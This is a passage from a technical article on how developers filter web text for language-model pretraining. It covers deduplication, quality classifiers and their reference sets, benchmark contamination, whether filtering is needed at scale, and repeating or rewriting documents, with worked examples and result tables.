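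Wang and colleagues compared this policy with others by training models on 295 billion tokens from each version of FineWeb-Edu. Judging by the size of their starting dataset, they used the larger, less selective release.

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash across the whole dataset | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
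| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then copies by frequency and length | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Running MinHash across the whole dataset lowered the average score slightly, and removing repeated passages as well raised it above the starting score. Keeping only one copy of each passage scored lower than the two methods that leave infrequent ones in place. Those two methods differ by 0.11 points, too little to show which is better, and the full range in the table is 1.4 points. The models were trained on less than 5% of the original 6.28 trillion tokens, so their training data contained few copies in any case.

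## Quality classifiers and the texts they are taught to prefer

Deduplication and fixed rules can leave both a personal blog and a page of keyword spam in the data. Developers try to separate them with a quality classifier, a model that scores each document. They choose a reference set of text they want more of and train the model to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a document resembles the reference set, not necessarily that it is well written.

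The main recipes differ more in what they count as good text than in the software they use:

| Recipe | What counts as good text | Scoring model | What the developers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet (2019) | Wikipedia | small language model | everything, sorted into thirds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | pages shared on Reddit, Wikipedia, books | linear classifier | a random draw that strongly favors high scores |
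| LLaMA (2023) | pages that Wikipedia cites | linear classifier | pages above an unpublished cutoff |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | pages to which a language model gives high grades for educational value | small model that copies the grades | grade 3 and above, out of 5 |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | chatbot answers and a Reddit explanation forum | fastText | the top 10% |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | DCLM's reference set and language-model grades | three classifiers combined | text in five quality bands |
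| Dolma 3 (2025) | DCLM's reference set and more chatbot conversations | fastText | text in twenty quality bands |
| Atlantic-CC (2026) | a written description | three small models that imitate a large one | text that fits the description |

### Likeness to Wikipedia

CCNet scores text by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. For each of 48 languages, Meta trained a small model on that language's Wikipedia. The model estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it. If the N tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

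perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. A phrase with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05 has a perplexity of about 14, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. If the model was trained on Wikipedia, low perplexity means that a text resembles Wikipedia.

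CCNet sets two cut points for each language, which divide the text into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. It keeps all three and lets users choose among them. In Meta's own evaluation, word vectors trained on the head of the English text did better on word-similarity tests than vectors trained on the tail.

Perplexity scores can be wrong in both directions. Repetitive text scores well, as DeepMind had objected, while dialogue, jokes and first-person stories score badly because an encyclopedia contains little of them. Developers still use perplexity labels, usually together with another score. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) combined them with a newer classifier to choose French web text, and dropped everything labeled "tail".

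### Pages that people had already approved

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell approved text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The approved text was Wikipedia, books and WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2. Penedo and colleagues describe WebText as pages outside Wikipedia that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

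OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. For each document with score s, its software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 − s. With the setting OpenAI chose, the probability of keeping a document works out to (2 − s)^(−9):

| Classifier score | Chance that the document stays |
|---|---|
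| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

A few low-scoring pages therefore remain in the dataset. OpenAI chose the setting so that the remaining pages' scores would be distributed like WebText's. Filtering and deduplication left 570 gigabytes of text, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI did not report how a model trained without the classifier would have performed, so GPT-3's performance is not evidence that the filter helped. EleutherAI also filtered Pile-CC by similarity to WebText.

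Meta's LLaMA recipe combined CCNet's perplexity filter with a linear classifier that distinguished pages cited in Wikipedia from random pages. The perplexity filter favors prose that reads like an encyclopedia, whereas the classifier favors pages like those Wikipedia cites, including news reports, journal articles and official documents, which often read differently. Meta published neither the threshold nor a comparison with unfiltered text. Together AI used a similar classifier to build its first RedPajama dataset, an attempt to reproduce LLaMA's data.

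### How the same facts get different scores

Later recipes mostly use fastText, which many developers also use for language identification. The quality classifier works the same way, but its labels are "good" and "ordinary" instead of languages. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, explains that a model based only on single words ignores their order. FastText can therefore also use pairs of neighboring words as features. To save memory, it uses a hash function to assign all the pairs to 10 million slots, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a slot.

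Here is a simplified example with word pairs only and invented weights. Two people explain the same thing:

> A: Bread rises because the yeast makes gas.
>
> B: Yeast makes gas so yeah bread rises.

Each sentence has six word pairs, three of which appear in both. The table gives the weights that two classifiers might learn, one from a reference set of written explanations and the other from a reference set of casual chat.

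| Word pair | Sentence | Weight, explanations as reference | Weight, casual chat as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread rises | A and B | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| yeast makes | A and B | +0.9 | 0 |
| makes gas | A and B | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| rises because | A | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| because the | A | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| the yeast | A | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| gas so | B | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| so yeah | B | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| yeah bread | B | −1.2 | +1.2 |

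The classifier averages the weights in a sentence to get z, then converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is the sentence's score. With explanations as the reference set, the average for A is 8.4 / 6 = 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80. The average for B is −4.2 / 6 = −0.7, which gives a score of 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 keeps A and drops B. With casual chat as the reference set, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.73, so the same threshold keeps B and drops A.

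The three pairs that carry the content count equally for both sentences, so the difference comes from the connecting words. Neither classifier checks whether yeast makes gas, so a false sentence in the style of A would score about as well as the true one.

Because fastText averages over the whole document, a single "so yeah" in a 1,000-word article hardly changes the score, whereas a single match with C4's word list removes the page. But in a page written entirely in B's style, nearly every sentence lowers the score.

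### FineWeb-Edu and grades for educational value

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues created the reference set by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's chat models, grade 460,000 random pages from an early 2024 snapshot for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They instructed the model to award points one criterion at a time, which worked better than asking for a single overall rating. They also instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

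Grading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small model to copy the grades:

1. An existing embedding model, which the team left unchanged, turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A linear regression learns to predict the grade from those numbers, using 410,000 of the graded pages.
3. The software rounds each predicted grade to a whole number and keeps the page if the result is 3 or more.

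The small model's decisions to keep or drop the other 50,000 graded pages had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's grades. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and about 9% of its tokens, or 1.3 trillion, passed.

To test the result, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each:

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33% | 37% |
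| ARC (grade-school science questions) | 46% | 57% |

Guessing among four answers gives about 25% on MMLU, so the gain is larger than it looks. The FineWeb model scored 8 points above chance and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 12 points above it. The FineWeb-Edu model also learned faster, reaching 33.6% after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score.

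The grading instructions have much in common with the benchmarks. Llama was instructed to look for school-level material, and ARC consists of school science questions. The classifier also changed the mix of subjects, favoring pages on education, history, culture and politics over pages on business, entertainment, travel and real estate. The model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting general web text and Reddit posts, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

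Penedo and colleagues set the threshold at 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, so they knew that educational text was not better for everything. Godey and colleagues cite later research by Wettig and others, which attributed much of FineWeb-Edu's success to selecting domains that happen to suit the benchmarks. The training comparison shows that the filter improves scores on school-like tests, but it doesn't show that the filter finds better text.

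### DCLM's chatbot answers and Reddit explanations

The DCLM team used a fastText classifier with about 400,000 training documents, half good and half ordinary. The ordinary ones were random pages from its version of RefinedWeb. The good ones came from two sources:

- OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, mostly written by OpenAI's GPT-4.
- r/ExplainLikeImFive is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team joined each question with its most upvoted answers.

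*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this reference set consists mainly of instructions, questions and answers, rather than the prose found in encyclopedias or books. The classifier favors pages that resemble answers from a model such as GPT-4, so that model's output strongly influences what counts as good text.

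Before settling on this design, the team compared several ways of selecting text, using models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 29 billion tokens. The scores on the 22 core tasks were:

| Selection method | Score on the core tasks |
|---|---|
| PageRank (the pages with the best links) | 26.1 |
| No quality filter | 27.5 |
| A language model answers whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
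| fastText with chatbot answers and Reddit explanations | 30.2 |

The kind of classifier that needs the least compute scored highest, ahead of a language model that needs much more. Filtering by PageRank did worse than not filtering, which fits Ostendorff's finding that a site's place in the link graph is a poor guide to the value of its text.

The team then used the same software and changed only the examples of good text. Each time, it kept the top 10% of documents and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from them.

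| Good examples | Core tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (an imitation of GPT-3's reference set) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The MMLU scores are all close to the 25 expected from guessing, so the core tasks are the better guide. Core-task scores vary by more than six points, and the reference set is the only difference. Wikipedia, the source that CCNet relied on, is among the weaker choices here, plausibly because most of these benchmarks contain questions, as do most documents in the best-scoring set.

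With the classifier chosen, the team built DCLM-Baseline and compared it with FineWeb-Edu by training 7-billion-parameter models on each:

| Dataset | Training tokens | Core tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline, with small additions | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 |

In 2024, the last result was close to that of Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained on about six times as many tokens. The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is weaker evidence than the test of reference sets, because the two datasets also differ in text extraction, rules and deduplication, and the DCLM team had used the same core tasks to help choose its classifier. Still, a 13.5-point gap on MMLU at equal training length is too large to dismiss as noise.

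All of these models are small by current standards. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes pretraining as surprisingly resilient to poorly filtered text, so it is unclear whether strict filters are still worth using for larger models.

### Combining classifiers

DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's give high scores to different pages, so a developer who uses only one will miss text that the other would keep. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two others, which repeat the FineWeb-Edu method but use different language models as graders. One uses Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and the other uses NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B.

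The classifiers score documents on different scales, so the team used each classifier's scores to sort them into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19, with the top 5% in group 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. For example, a clear explanation of tax law placed in groups 19, 14 and 9 would have a final score of 19.

This rule gives the top score to more than 5% of documents. The share would be 5% if the three classifiers always agreed and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if their judgments were unrelated. Because they partly agree, the real share is between the two. The team then merged the 20 scores into five quality bands, after checking how much a partly trained model improved with additional training on text with each score.

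NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC than with DCLM. This gain cannot be attributed to the classifiers alone, because the high-quality part also includes text that a language model rewrote.

*GneissWeb* (2025) describes how IBM also combined classifiers, pairing DCLM's with one it trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had marked as highly educational. Both are fastText models, so together they need little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens.

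The Olmo team kept a single fastText classifier for Dolma 3 but added UltraChat (conversations generated with ChatGPT) and WildChat (real conversations between ChatGPT and its users) to DCLM's reference set. These additions moved the definition of quality further toward chatbot conversation. The ordinary examples came from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb. The classifier scores each document without dropping any. The team then sorted the text into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and decided later how much to take from each.

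Marin's system is similar but coarser. According to Held, it sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, 200 groups in all. A classifier that gives high scores to questions and answers will rank most poetry, for example, below most technical help pages. Separating the topics lets a developer keep the best of each.

### A written description in place of examples

The method behind Atlantic-CC no longer needs a set of good examples. In the first version, which Liang calls GC-LLM, a language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean training text or discards it.

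FineWeb-Edu's prompt was already a kind of written description, but Llama could only grade pages that other software had extracted and filtered. GC-LLM can also extract a good article from a page full of menus or remove the comments below it, which partly explains why it keeps so much text. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's recipe and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. By these figures, Nemotron-CC's recipe yields about ten times as many tokens as DCLM's, so most of GC-LLM's advantage over DCLM comes from keeping pages that a strict top-10% cutoff discards.

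Liang compared the datasets with models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their bits per byte, which is closely related to perplexity:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / (number of bytes in the text)

Measuring bits per byte instead of bits per token makes results comparable between models with different tokenizers. Lower values are better. Because a model's predictions can be used to compress text, a difference in bits per byte corresponds to a difference in compressed size. If one model needs 1,000 bits to encode a 1,000-byte passage, a model with 12.9% fewer bits per byte needs 871.

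Models trained on GC-LLM's text had up to 12.9% lower bits per byte than those trained on DCLM's or Nemotron-CC's text, though the typical gain was smaller. Unlike the benchmarks in the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu comparisons, bits per byte measures how well a model predicts whatever texts are in the test collection, whether or not they look like exam questions. A recipe that keeps a wide range of text has an advantage on this measure, just as a recipe built on questions and answers has one on MMLU.

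Running a large language model over the whole archive would take too much computation, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a 26-million-parameter transformer and a 68-million-parameter model of the BERT type, which reads a whole passage at once. The smaller models settle the easy cases and leave fewer documents for the larger ones. The cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of the decisions to keep or discard.

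An agreement rate like that is hard to judge without knowing how many pages the large model rejected. If it rejected 80%, a program that rejected every page would match 80% of its decisions. The training results are better evidence. Text from the cascade lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger models, so the cascade worked better as a filter than the large model it imitates. This is possibly because the cascade needs less computation, so it can process more pages and give the models more distinct text, but this is a guess.

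Liang used the cascade to build the 17.1-trillion-token Atlantic-CC and released the code and models. The written specification has a practical advantage over a reference set because anyone can read and debate it, but it does not make the selection neutral. The large model still has to interpret words such as "useful", and the small models learn its interpretation, including its mistakes.

### Why benchmark questions score so well

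Quality classifiers can also raise the share of test questions in the training data. This benchmark contamination can inflate the scores that developers use to compare classifiers.

Godey and colleagues built their own classifier while training French and English models at Inria, a French research institute, because they wanted to avoid the school-subject bias of FineWeb-Edu. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a small multilingual model to predict these labels. On 10,000 test documents, it matched Llama's label 81% of the time and confused low with high in only 109 cases.

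In a small trial, the definition seemed to work. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens, did about equally well whether they were trained on the top 10% of documents by this classifier or on FineWeb-Edu, and both did better than models trained on unfiltered text. The full-size models had disappointing benchmark scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 51.8 on HellaSwag, against 68.3 for Ai2's smaller OLMo-2-1B. But when another language model judged writing samples, it tended to prefer Gaperon's to those of comparable models, in both French and English.

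Godey and colleagues had expected lower scores, but not a gap of this size. They say several technical choices may have contributed, including low-precision training and the mix of data. They also looked for test questions in their competitors' training data.

A search for the exact wording of MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of Ai2's models found about 1% of the questions in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2. OLMo-1 used Dolma, which had no quality classifier apart from its language and toxicity filters. OLMo-2 used DCLM's data, among other sources. One educational site in DCLM's data contains a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations.

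The 24% is a rough estimate. Some questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", match by accident, and the search misses others because websites format them differently. The two training mixes also differ in more than their filters, so the increase alone doesn't show that the classifier caused it.

In a more direct test, Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, 15 of them from MMLU, in a large sample of web text and ranked all the documents with several quality classifiers. The classifiers tended to give the benchmark questions very high scores. This is expected given the reference sets, since a test question with its answer and an explanation closely resembles a chatbot's reply or a good school lesson.

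The less text a filter keeps, the more it can concentrate leaked benchmark questions. Suppose one page in a million contains benchmark questions, and a filter keeps the top 10% of all pages. If every benchmark page is in that top 10%, the filtered text has ten such pages per million. A filter that keeps only 2% could raise the share fifty times. The number of leaked questions stays the same, but they will appear far more often in the training data of a model that trains on a fixed number of tokens.

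Whether this raises scores much is less certain. Godey and colleagues compared how models did on the matched MMLU questions and on the rest:

| Model | Advantage on matched questions, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.2 |
| Gaperon-Young-8B | 6.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 3.8 |

Every model did better on the matched questions, including models that had not trained on OLMo-2's data. The questions may have leaked into every model's training data, or they may be easier. Godey and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these explanations.

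They also deliberately contaminated one of their models by continuing its training on a mix that included the benchmark test sets, which made up as much as 75% of the data in one version. The scores rose to the level of competing models, even on some benchmarks that were not in the mix, and the writing became moderately worse. Even at 75%, a much larger share than in ordinary leakage, the model only modestly outperformed other open models.

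The DCLM team had run the opposite test in 2024. It removed the documents that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag, trained again and found no drop in scores. This suggests that leaked questions do not explain DCLM-Baseline's lead over other datasets, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models memorize more, so the result may not hold for them.

Developers can reduce the problem by searching for test questions after filtering the text. Held's team removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which took out 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.06% of what was left after deduplication. The method finds copies but misses questions that a website has reworded, translated or broken up with other text, and a quality classifier may well give those a high score too.

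## How much text to keep, repeat or rewrite

A strict filter can leave too little text for a large model. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool, or 1.6%, and only about 1.0 trillion of them are distinct. Meta trained even its smallest Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with DCLM-Baseline alone would take about four passes, and each distinct document would appear about 15 times on average. Su and colleagues cite work by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which the benefit of extra passes shrank after the fourth.

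Developers can loosen the filter, repeat the best documents, or have a language model rewrite documents that the filter would reject.

### Filters that are too strict

Researchers had doubts about strict filtering before text became scarce. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) filtered Common Crawl with GPT-3's method, which combines a classifier's score with a random draw. The six settings tested discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. For each setting, Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the remaining text, so a stricter filter changed the kind of text but not the amount.

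Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. On almost every task, some milder setting beat the strictest one. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for a goal stops working once people optimize hard for it. The classifier had learned to recognize pages like those that Reddit users link to, so a very strict filter keeps pages that superficially resemble them and drops good writing of other kinds.

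To test this, Gao trained another classifier to tell books from web pages and counted the book-like documents that each filter kept. Their share stayed level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of documents resembling medical abstracts began to fall earlier. Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers.

Fixed rules can also discard good text. In 13 snapshots, Su and colleagues counted the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates highly. Extraction with trafilatura followed by the usual rules left 80 billion, while jusText without the rules left 127 billion. The team then applied the rules only to low-scoring documents. A model trained on the resulting text scored 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 55.4% for a model trained on the trafilatura version, and both averaged 60.6 on other tasks. Nemotron-CC therefore exempts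 high-scoring documents from the rules.

### Training on everything

Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford went much further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026. They asked whether a large enough model, trained for long enough, needs a filter at all. Nobody outside the largest companies can afford to train on the whole archive, so they shrank the problem. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and applied each filter to that sample:

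| Version of the sample | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM-Baseline recipe | 2.1% | 14 million |

The three single filters in the table each ran on the full sample. All five filtered versions are subsets of the unfiltered one, so the experiment tests whether the discarded text is useful or harmful.

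The team trained models of several sizes on each version, often with many passes over the data. Model sizes across the whole study ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and random guessing would give about 10.8. The test texts came from the English part of C4, from FineWeb-Edu and from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like documents written by a language model.

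A small model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on any of the four looser filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions after enough training steps, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

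The DCLM-Baseline version has only 14 million tokens, which is very little for such models. The team therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, about seven times its proportional share. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The team also added two kinds of junk text, random strings built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words and additional Common Crawl documents with their words in random order. The random strings hurt small models but did less harm as the models grew. The shuffled documents helped a model with 330 million parameters once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens, even when they outnumbered the normal text several times over. Only the model given the largest amount, eight times the original sample, had not yet caught up. A shuffled sentence about France and its capital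 still puts "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that the words are related.

A simple mathematical model shows why size could matter this much. Suppose the data mixes k tasks with unrelated inputs, and a linear model has room for r of them. If σ₁ to σ_k measure the strength of the tasks in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

error = noise + σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_k

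If junk has strength 5 and two useful tasks have strengths 3 and 1, a model with room for one task learns the junk and has an extra error of 3² + 1² = 10. A model with room for three learns everything, so the junk adds no error. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments show the same pattern.

### How far the result reaches

The comparison leaves out the cost of training. A developer with a limited budget cannot train a model on everything for many passes, so choosing better text still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. The Stanford team also expects filtering to remain important wherever computation is the bottleneck.

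To estimate when the full archive would become the better choice, the team enlarged its sample to 10 billion tokens and compared it only with the text kept by RefinedWeb's rules. With a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text did better after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. With 80 million parameters, it never did better at the largest size. The team fitted curves to these crossing points, using the standard estimate that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations. It fitted them once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four passes through the data, and both fits put the crossover for the 240-trillion-token pool near 10^30 operations. The team estimates that the largest recent pretraining runs took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and cites a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

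This forecast extrapolates 24,000-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion. The two fits agree, but for very different models. By the same formula, 10^30 operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 passes through the pool at 600 tokens per parameter, or one with about 170 trillion parameters for four passes. The figure suggests only that the crossover is far off, but not absurdly far.

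A random sample of 670 million tokens contains hardly any duplicates, while the archive is full of them. The Stanford team doubts that this difference would change its conclusion, but did not test it. The team also used text from before 2023, which probably contains little AI-generated writing.

The choice of measure matters too. According to the Stanford team's account of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), a study of quality classifiers at Apple, such filters may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Ranking by loss could therefore understate how much a classifier helps with question answering, although two of the Stanford team's three test sets are filtered web text, which should have favored the filtered versions. The team also ran three easy benchmarks, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trend.

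Finally, the result depends on what the rejected text contains. Random strings are easy for a large model to ignore, but fluent pages with false statements would teach it false things. In a small check covering four MMLU subjects, the team searched the archive for pages related to the questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge them. On average, there were two to six supporting documents per question, depending on the subject, and fewer than 0.25 contradicting ones.

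### Repeating the best documents

A developer can instead keep a strict filter and make several passes through what is left. Fang and colleagues tested this with models of 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total. With ten passes, the model saw only 25 billion distinct tokens. The scores on DCLM's 22 core tasks were:

| Passes through the DCLM-Baseline text | Default weight decay | Best of three settings |
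|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Weight decay is a training setting that pulls the model's weights toward zero, which discourages memorization. With the default setting, ten passes lowered the score by six points. Doubling the weight decay reduced the drop to less than three points, and ten passes then beat a single pass through the RefinedWeb text, which is ten times larger.

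Fang and colleagues held the number of training tokens fixed, while the Stanford team trained on each dataset for as many passes as were useful, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Fang and colleagues expect a few passes through the looser dataset to beat many passes through the strict one when text is much scarcer than computation.

Repeating a whole dataset treats its best and worst documents alike. The Olmo team chose a different number of copies for each quality band, a method it calls quality-aware upsampling. After deduplication, *Olmo 3* sets a curve for each of 24 topics. The curve gives the average number of copies for a document at quality percentile x, where x runs from 0 to 1:

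f(x) = 0 for x < 0.4, and C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) above that

The bottom 40% of each topic is therefore dropped. The software searches for values of C, p and λ that make the average of f over the whole topic equal the tokens wanted divided by the tokens available, without the best band averaging more than seven copies.

Suppose the developers want exactly as many tokens from a topic as it contains. The average of f must then be 1. One curve that fits has p = 2, λ = 0 and C = 13.9:

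| Quality percentile | Average copies per document |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0 |
| 40 to 45 | 0.01 |
| 65 to 70 | 1.1 |
| 80 to 85 | 2.5 |
| 95 to 100 | 4.6 |

The software would keep about one document in 86 from the lowest surviving band and more than four copies of each of the best documents.

The Olmo team compared its curves with flat filters, which keep the top documents and repeat them all equally. It trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and imitated the amount of repetition in a run of 4.51 trillion. The results are in bits per byte, so lower is better:

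| Selection | Questions and answers | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, 1.1 passes | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, 1.8 passes | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, 5.6 passes | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5%, 11.1 passes | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The team set the target size differently for the upsampled text and the flat filters, so the amount of repetition may not match. In a separate comparison, upsampling alone scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, closer to the flat filters but still ahead of all of them.

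The team chose the cap of seven copies based on its own trials. The cap is close to the roughly eight repeats that would do the most harm to a model with 7 billion parameters, if the trend that Chudnovsky and colleagues found extends to that size. The method also concentrates the risk of verbatim memorization in the documents that the classifier scores highest.

### Rewriting what the filter rejects

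Rewriting adds new wording instead of more copies. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had Mistral NeMo 12B, a medium-sized language model, rewrite documents using a prompt from earlier work by Pratyush Maini and others that asks for text in the style of Wikipedia. The model tended to oversimplify long passages, so the team split each document into segments, then rejoined the rewritten segments and deleted leftovers such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".

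| Source documents | What the model had to write | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (403 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style text | 336 billion |
| High quality (451 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style text | 373 billion |
| | Questions and answers | 500 billion |
| | Condensed passages | 158 billion |
| | Extracted knowledge | 304 billion |
| | Lists of facts | 203 billion |

Most of the 1.9 trillion new tokens therefore come from good pages, in up to five versions, and about 18% come from poor ones.

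The team measured the effect of rewriting low-quality documents by training two 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each, one with the original documents and one with the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the reported average on ten tasks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the ten individual scores average 53.9 and 55.3, a slightly smaller gain. The MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The team suspects that rewriting may have introduced false information, but it did not check the rewritten text for accuracy.

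In a longer run, a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its average over ten tasks was only half a point higher. The comparison shows that the dataset can support a long run, but it does not show how much rewriting contributes, because the rest of the two models' training data also differed.

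*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents REWIRE, a method for reusing pages that quality filters reject. It starts from documents that passed RefinedWeb's rules but had not yet been filtered by a quality classifier. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identifies the purpose of each document, then writes an improved version. The team uses a fastText classifier to select the best 10% of the rewritten documents and mixes them with the best 10% of the originals. About 82% of the rewritten documents came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded.

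For models with 7 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, adding rewritten text to the original text raised the core-task score from 42.0 to 44.5 and MMLU from 32.6% to 44.7%. Doubling the supply of original text instead raised them only to 42.5 and 35.6%. Rewritten text alone did worse than original text on the core tasks at the two smaller sizes tested.

The quality scores of pages and their rewritten versions were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.18), so the scores may reflect Llama's writing more than the original page. Nguyen and colleagues let Llama fill gaps from its own knowledge, so part of the MMLU gain could come from knowledge passed from Llama to the new model. The added text improved results in their tests of factual accuracy.

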